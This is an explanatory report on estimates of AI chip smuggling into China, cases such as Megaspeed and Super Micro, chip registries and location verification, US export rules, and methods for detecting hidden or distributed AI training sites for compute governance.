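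Epoch combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second estimate was based on vendors in China, of which reporters had found between 70 and 100. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. This gave about 700,000.

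The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central estimate assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of it, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be 1.25 times the documented amount if they have found 80%, and ten times if they have found 10%. The documented amount is also uncertain, because nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 comes from two cases, one involving Super Micro servers and the other the data-centre company Megaspeed, and neither had been proven in court when Epoch published.

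The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its 90% interval ran from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, then extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch compares the three in H100-equivalents:

| | 2024 | Total for 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | not estimated |
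| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are fairly close but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch reused parts of the CNAS model of the Chinese market. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the error probably affects all three.

Even the low end of Epoch's range is enough chips for almost three clusters of 100,000 H100s, though the chips are probably not in clusters of that size. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A state could buy chips in this market, since selling them is legal within China, but dozens of traders might notice that someone was buying them all. Larger shipments would suit a secret project better. In the Super Micro case,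 prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to one front company, which sent many of them on to China.

The same case shows how long it can take to bring charges. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch's table, that is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026, about ten months later. In that time, a single owner of all these chips could have completed three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Officials suspected something earlier, because BIS had stopped shipments to the front company well before the indictment, but stopping shipments doesn't recover chips that have already left.

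Open records show even less of the total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or half a percent of the amount in the Super Micro case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. It says its figures are almost certainly too low. Such records show which routes smugglers use better than they show how many chips smugglers move.

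### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in the region. Press figures cited by Epoch suggest that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

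This is chip accounting on the scale of one company, and it shows that a gap in the count doesn't prove diversion. The missing chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in a warehouse, on a ship or at a site that Nvidia hadn't catalogued. Epoch allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

A BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. According to Sky News Arabia, which relayed a New York Times report, Nvidia hardware was still in its original boxes, and American officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

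The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected sites and interviewed a former executive. The US Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has looked into whether someone falsely declared that servers were going to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

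Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* reports that in December 2025 the company said inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. The Turkish Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* reports that Megaspeed hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry in November 2026. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China, but such ties wouldn't show where the chips are. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, and nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

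More than two years have passed since the first visit, over twice the response time available to the leader in Gan's model. This case was also easier to investigate than a covert state project, since the company had a public name and three governments could inspect its premises or demand its records.

Those governments were enforcing different laws. Ekonomist notes that Singapore has no rule against transferring these chips to companies abroad, which may explain why its investigation concerns false declarations. Megaspeed is a domestic company to Singapore's regulators but a foreign one to BIS, so BIS, the agency that most wants to know where the chips went, depends on Singaporean officials whose own law may permit the transfer.

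### Registries and site checks

A registry would record the owner and authorised location of every chip by serial number. Inspectors could then check the chips in a data centre against the registry instead of the owner's own inventory. BIS doesn't have a registry for exported chips, though Avellar and Grunewald recommend one.

A matching serial number doesn't prove that the original equipment is still there. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the smugglers set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Tom's Hardware reports a similar accusation that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips on. Avellar and Grunewald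 advise inspectors to get the credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check them against the people present on arrival, and confirm that the equipment works. Switching on a random sample of chips and requesting an attestation (a statement signed with the chip's secret key) from each would expose fakes that have only a copied serial number.

Site visits are expensive, and BIS has few staff for the number of chips abroad. Inspectors can instead watch by video, through fixed cameras or one that an employee carries around the building. A company could replace the live video with an AI-generated one, so the inspector should give unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and site visits as highly effective.

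They rate another method just as highly, though nobody uses it for export controls yet. The verifier would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and return it. A chip secretly moved to another country would be hard to bring back in time.

The number of requests a verifier needs depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing. If an owner had lost 50,000 of 136,000 chips, ten random requests would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were missing, the verifier would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance, even with a registry of 20 million chips. But some owners will fail to produce a chip for innocent reasons, such as a lost record, so the verifier would need further checks before accusing anyone.

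These methods suit a company that wants to keep buying chips, because the seller can refuse the next order if an inspection goes badly. They also need the host country's consent, and a state can block all site checks by refusing entry. None of them can find chips that were never in the registry, including most chips that a state secretly makes for itself.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification checks a chip's position without a visit. It uses a landmark server, which is a computer that the verifier trusts and whose location is known. For example, a server in Singapore could be the landmark for a chip that should be across the strait in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

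1. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the landmark can't be more than

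d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip can't be there.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. A verifier could get a closer estimate by using typical network speeds, but an owner with an unusually fast private line could then make a chip seem nearer than it is. The limit based on the speed of light does not have this weakness. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

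The location check doesn't reveal the data on the chip or its exact position. IAPS estimates that updating the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million. The landmark servers would cost more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the IAPS figures as 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A basic version of the check has already worked on H100s, using servers rented from Google.

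If someone extracts a chip's secret key, another device can sign replies in Johor while the chip is in use elsewhere. Extracting the key would be beyond most resellers but perhaps not beyond a state with a good laboratory. Someone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify the measurements, so the verifier has to protect these servers as well as the chips.

The position is also too coarse to be useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, and light makes that round trip in one millisecond. Ordinary network and chip delays could easily be longer than that, so a landmark in Hanoi might not be enough to show which side of the border a chip was on. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area but cannot give an address.

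Some chips won't respond. A chip in a box or on a ship has no connection, so the method can't detect diversion before installation. Older models such as the A100 came out before Nvidia added the attestation feature that the H100 test used. An owner can also refuse to install the update or disconnect the chips from the internet, as a covert project would. The verifier then learns only that the chips aren't responding. If one chip in 200 were offline for repairs on an average day, 100,000 out of 20 million chips would be unresponsive for innocent reasons.

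A rule can require owners to explain within a few days why a chip has stopped replying, and to accept a visit if they can't. This should deter a trader who wants to stay in business. If a state already has the chips, the verifier at least learns which ones are missing, when they last replied and who had them. The verifier learns nothing this way about chips that the state made itself without a feature for replying.

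### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a commercial tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. According to Infobae, the company confirmed at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

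Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000. The new requirement should increase coverage, though it applies only to selected customers. It also leaves Nvidia in charge of the tool. The American government may accept that because it can inspect Nvidia, but a Chinese verifier would have no reason to trust the tool.

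The industry had long resisted mandatory tracking. In July 2025 two trade groups called the requirements in the Chip Security Act burdensome and asked for a review of whether they were technically feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described them as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Yet Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately they could do it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says the company never put it in writing. The test on H100s and the new requirement for Fleet Intelligence support Foster's view that the basic technology works, but they don't show that it would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

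Beijing objects on security grounds instead. In 2025 Chinese authorities raised doubts about the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently because of the proposed tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or remote off switches. Verifying location by signal requires neither, but foreign buyers have to trust the manufacturer about what else an update does. If enough customers distrust tracked chips, they may buy from Huawei instead, leaving the United States less able to monitor them. This is more of a long-term risk, because Huawei's chips are still considerably less capable than Nvidia's.

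The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The bill gained support in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing rejects that claim. Lau and colleagues report that Huang returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board.

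The bill is now close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman who needed to approve it had done so the day before. Congress hadn't yet released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one is likely to pass too.

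The bill's effect would depend on the method the Commerce Department chooses. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Infobae reports that companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. Sworn statements would add little, because smugglers already falsify paperwork. Signals are the hardest to evade and, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Infobae cites, the cheapest. The bill wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip, though Foster plans to propose licences that chips would need to run.

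### Renting chips instead of buying them

In the mid-2020s Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but apparently could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. Megaspeed's known business worked this way, so even a perfect count of its chips wouldn't have shown who was using them.

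On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict such remote access. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a company with headquarters or a parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already in place, so an operator needs a licence if its data centre later starts serving such a customer above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, or until mid-February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November as planned.

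The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, which is also the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the useful rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

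Suppliers can't avoid the rule by failing to ask, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They have to ask whether companies in the restricted countries own or control a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, they have to resolve the problem before they ship. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed the more direct approach of having American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models.

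Customers could still split their work between providers, as they could under a domestic threshold. Fourteen contracts for just under 750 H100s each would give a customer more than 10,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months if the sites worked together efficiently. The rule adds together data centres that share a workload, so this arrangement would probably require a licence, but the customer could hide it by using a different shell company for each contract.

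The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered chips bought to serve Chinese customers from third countries. Congress may settle the matter through the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions on remote access and is another of the chip bills due to go into the defence bill.

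BIS also needs a way to influence data centres outside its jurisdiction. Its main leverage is future supply, since an operator that breaks the rule may not get any more American chips. This matters a great deal to a company that is still expanding, less to one that has all the chips it needs, and not at all to a data centre that uses only Chinese chips with no American content.

The same rule now requires a licence to export specified chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Shipments for American-owned companies are exempt if they are reported every month, with the product, quantity, date, destination and parties involved. These reports would give BIS a current record of chips entering the five countries, though not of chips leaving them.

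Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing the two could reveal a discrepancy without a physical inspection. At the figure used earlier, 50,000 H100s need about 64 megawatts for the servers alone, so an operator that had imported that many and used much less power would have to show that the chips not accounted for were idle or still in their boxes.

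## Could a hidden data centre be found?

A verifier who knows that 50,000 chips are missing still has to find the building they are in. Working chips turn electricity into heat, so a data centre needs a large power supply and cooling equipment, and some of both is usually outdoors. Building work, purchases and staff communications can also reveal a site. All of these signals are weaker for smaller sites, and the owner can weaken some of them further.

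### What each method observes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, sit around the building or on its roof, and backup generators stand in a row beside it. A nearby substation lowers the voltage of the grid supply.

The cooling equipment also gives an idea of the site's size. An analyst counts the units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove from the specifications of similar products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are less precise, and Epoch expects four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. Mistaking one type of cooling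 for another causes larger errors, and once led Epoch to estimate 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

A data centre's construction is easier to follow than its operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* traced the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Satellite images can thus expose a false claim about a known site.

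Finding an unknown site is harder. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and nothing to suggest a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical images are not well suited to finding unknown data centres. Commercial images also cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering a country the size of China or the United States would cost more than $140 million. A government with its own satellites avoids that cost but still has to examine the images. It has some time to search, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, far longer than a large training run may last.

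Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. In one image in Friedland (2025), a data centre is visibly warmer than the infrastructure around it. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images from space, says a 3.5-metre-resolution image revealed activity inside a very large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. That site mines bitcoin, so the heat showed that machines were running but not that they were doing AI work. At this resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels, and a shipping container covers two or three.

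Electricity records can help distinguish a data centre, which draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, from offices and shops, which use more by day. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories also draw steady power, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The utility holds the records, so a foreign verifier needs its cooperation. Some data centres also have their own power plants, so Scher and Thiergart suggest watching off-grid generation as well as the grid.

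A large site also needs many specialised parts besides chips, and buying them leaves records. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private records to find undeclared sites. This can work across borders, because a firm that makes large chillers or transformers may be subject to the verifier's laws even when the buyer isn't. It works less well against a state whose own industry makes the parts.

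Intercepting a data centre's traffic is of limited use for finding it. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but nearly all of it stays on the site's internal network, and the external traffic is modest and irregular. Intelligence agencies would probably learn more from the communications of the people running the project. They can also measure vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions, but the sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about one building but can't be used to search a country.

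### One site at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) ask at what size each method stops working. The table shows one site at sizes from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. The last column uses the same useful rate per chip as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What looks similar | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large outdoor plant | Large cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
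| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, factories, large campuses | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to notice if nobody hides it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site about twice that size, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment.

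At 10,000, the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The power draw is less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, a range that Pilz and Heim thought was probably too low. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, averaging 75 MW each, and many factories that run day and night.

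At 1,000, the site no longer needs cooling towers. Its chillers are long boxes on the roof or the ground, like those at a hospital or a hotel. It could be confused with an uncertain number of data centres, from about 1,300 to 30,000. At 100, neither the cooling nor the power draw stands out. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they show the same ordinary equipment, and a state can close its airspace to them.

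As the last column shows, a site of 10,000 can pass 10^26 FLOP within a year, so a verifier enforcing that limit is mostly looking for sites that satellite images can reveal, unless the violator divides the work among smaller sites. Some proposed agreements set much lower limits. One would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, which a site of 1,000 could pass in a year. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP, which a site of 100 could pass.

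Better chips also make the same computing power harder to find. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028 but only 395 MW of computing equipment. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 MW, and a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000. A search that reliably found every site above 10 MW could then miss a cluster more than twice as powerful as the largest it could miss today.

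### The test behind the 10 MW figure

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that only one open analysis supports the claim that satellite images reliably reveal sites above 10 MW. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program for recognising data centres in such images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

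Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies with sharper images and more analysts may do better.

A program used for searching must also avoid false alarms, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many Clymer's program produced. If it wrongly flagged 1% of buildings, a search of 20,000 large buildings would leave inspectors with 200 false alarms to rule out.

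Telling an AI data centre from an ordinary one is harder still. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a model to rank sites by how likely they are to be used for AI, based on published details including power capacity, cooling and power use per server rack. The model only ranks sites because few owners disclose that a site is for AI, and a site without such a disclosure may still be one. A foreign verifier looking at an undeclared site would have fewer details to work with.

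### Undisclosed and concealed sites

The available evidence is mostly about undisclosed sites, meaning those whose location or purpose the owner hasn't published, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons. Less of it is about concealed sites, whose owners are trying to avoid being found.

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten had earlier put the figure at 15%, so open research has progressed rapidly. The other 55% is not necessarily hidden, because the database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. Epoch says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. The search for data centres, described in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, relies heavily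 on news, permits and company statements, which someone building a secret site would try not to produce.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents to be mostly detectable if they aren't deliberately concealed. If sites are concealed, they think a verifier can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. They consider concealment under-investigated and are very uncertain about what it can achieve. Their only upper bound is a rough one from chip accounting. A hidden site can't contain more chips than the total without a known owner, which is perhaps a million.

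*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, though some risk remains.

Nuclear history gives some reason to think a hidden data centre could be found. Iran began building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in about 2006. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before it started enriching uranium. But the historical record includes only the secret sites that were found, so it can't show what share a search would find. There may also be less time to find a data centre before it becomes useful. It can start work soon after its chips arrive, while an enrichment plant is useless until someone has built and tested thousands of specialised machines.

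### Does spreading the training over many sites defeat detection?

A developer could also avoid a large site by distributing training across several smaller ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges a compressed summary of the changes with the others. The sites average these changes and continue. Because they communicate only occasionally, they can use far slower connections than those between chips inside a data centre.

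Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a well-funded developer under strict rules. No site may exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would require registration. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and the developer has about two years. The simulation estimates the useful compute as

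useful compute = operations performed × efficiency,

where efficiency falls below 1 because the copies drift apart between exchanges and the compressed summaries lose some information. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model. The developer ends up training a smaller model for longer than is ideal, so the result is worse than the same compute would produce in one place.

| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute an efficient single site would need for an equally good model |
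|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | slightly over 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A site with 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of the smallest size in the earlier table, so satellite images and power records would be almost useless for finding it. But training with 10^26 FLOP by this method costs over 120 times as much as training with 10^25, and the resulting model is only about as good as one that an efficient site could train with a fifth of the compute. Rahman considers this comparison too harsh on moderately overtrained models, since developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run. Costs rise much more slowly if the sites can be larger, so a low registration limit makes evasion considerably harder.

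The figures for the largest runs are the least certain. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to up to 250 times as many. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. It performed better than the simulation assumed, which suggests that some of the assumptions were too cautious. But the simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that delays at individual sites don't hold up the rest. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the legal thresholds, but is not confident about the exact cost above 10^26 FLOP.

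Spreading the work out creates other opportunities to detect it. The developer has to buy more chips in total, equip more places and employ more people. Rahman rates how well six countermeasures would work:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state actors | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
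| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Rahman recommends the first four. Slowing everyone's internet connection would be an extreme burden on the public, and monitoring traffic would probably fail because the sites exchange so little data.

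Existing thresholds count only a cluster's speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site below the limit can hold a larger model than the limit was meant to allow. Rahman would therefore also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP training run by about 50%, from $31 million to roughly $46 million, which might deter a small company but is unlikely to deter a state.

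Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a project that uses more sites. If one person at each site understood the project and had a 0.02% chance a year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report a year would be 61% with 4,706 sites, but only 0.7% with 34. Evidence found at one site may also lead inspectors to others. With newer training methods, training can continue after some sites are lost, so Rahman advises inspecting the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

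Rahman concludes that these measures together would restore the ability to monitor distributed training. The ratings support this better for companies than for states, because none of the six measures is rated high against states. The measures also take time to put in place, and location checks don't work on many older chips.

### Combining weak signals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the agreement with the 16-chip limit. In response to the objection that states would cheat, MIRI argues that supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make a large covert project hard to hide, even if each method is unreliable. Probability theory can show how far this argument holds.

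Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden site. It makes three checks, of satellite images, power use and suppliers' records, which would miss 50%, 60% and 50% of such sites. The figures are illustrative. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three checks miss a site that exists is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

If the checks never raise a false alarm and all three find nothing, the chance that a site exists is

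(0.05 × 0.15) / (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95) ≈ 0.8%.

Three poor checks have therefore reduced the verifier's suspicion by more than a factor of six.

But the misses probably aren't independent, because an owner who hides a site from one method will try to hide it from the others too. Suppose half of the possible sites are well concealed, and the checks miss 90%, 95% and 90% of these. They miss only 10%, 25% and 10% of the rest, so each check is as good on average as before. A hidden site now escapes all three checks 39% of the time, and finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists only to 2%. In the worst case, the other two checks also miss every site that one of the better checks misses, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 2.6%.

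Repeating the search then helps much less. If all misses were independent, a second round that found nothing would reduce the probability from 0.8% to about 0.1%. In the example with well-concealed sites, it would fall only from 2% to 1.5%, because almost any site still undiscovered would be well concealed. The verifier would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as an insider's report, which doesn't depend on what the building looks like.

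False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose again that the checks are independent, and that each one raises a false alarm in 10% of searches of a country with no hidden site.

| Result of the three checks | Chance that a hidden site exists |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 1.1% |
| At least one alarm | 14% |
| At least two alarms | 46% |
| Three alarms | 84% |

A single alarm would justify a closer look but not an accusation. Even three alarms may mislead, since an ordinary factory can have large cooling equipment, a steady power draw and suspicious purchases. If innocent sites set off all three checks in 1% of searches, three alarms would mean only a 34% chance of a hidden site. The verifier would then need to see inside the building, which a state may refuse.

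The result also depends on how likely a government thought a hidden data centre was before the search. A rival government that started at 30% instead of 5% would still put the probability at 6% after three independent checks raised no alarm. The same search could therefore reassure one government while a more suspicious one prepares to restart its own programme.

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced this problem in 1963. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

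### Searching at home

A government looking for sites in its own territory can replace much of this guesswork with records. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which states the generators' number and power. For one group of buildings in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, including satellite images and direct reports of power capacity. The resulting figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

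xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how analysts can combine records and images. The local utility published a satellite image marked with two substations and their capacities, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, so analysts inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's statements broadly confirmed this.

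According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines on the site, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A satellite image in October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines the authorities had approved by then. A foreign verifier could have counted the turbines from space, but it would have needed the permit to know there were too many.

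A domestic regulator can search smaller sites in the same way. Suppose utilities identify 5,000 customers with a steady draw of 1 MW or more. Ten teams, each visiting two sites a day, could inspect them all in 250 working days, and most visits would be unnecessary because the customer is a known hospital or factory. The regulator could therefore find sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellite images can't reliably distinguish. This wouldn't work at 100 kW, because the United States has millions of customers that draw that much, and visiting two million of them at the same pace would take 400 years.

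Finding a data centre may not reveal who is using it, because many developers rent computing capacity and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. A domestic regulator with the right powers can demand the contract from the owner, but a foreign verifier may know a site's size to within a factor of 1.4 and still not know whose models run there.

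## Can a monitored data centre prove what its chips computed?

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a data centre's chips whether they are serving customers, training a model within the rules or training one far above the limit. The operator could prove which by handing over its code, data and model weights, but these are its most valuable secrets, and a rival state might want them as much as it wants compliance. The verifier therefore needs evidence of what the chips computed that doesn't reveal those secrets.

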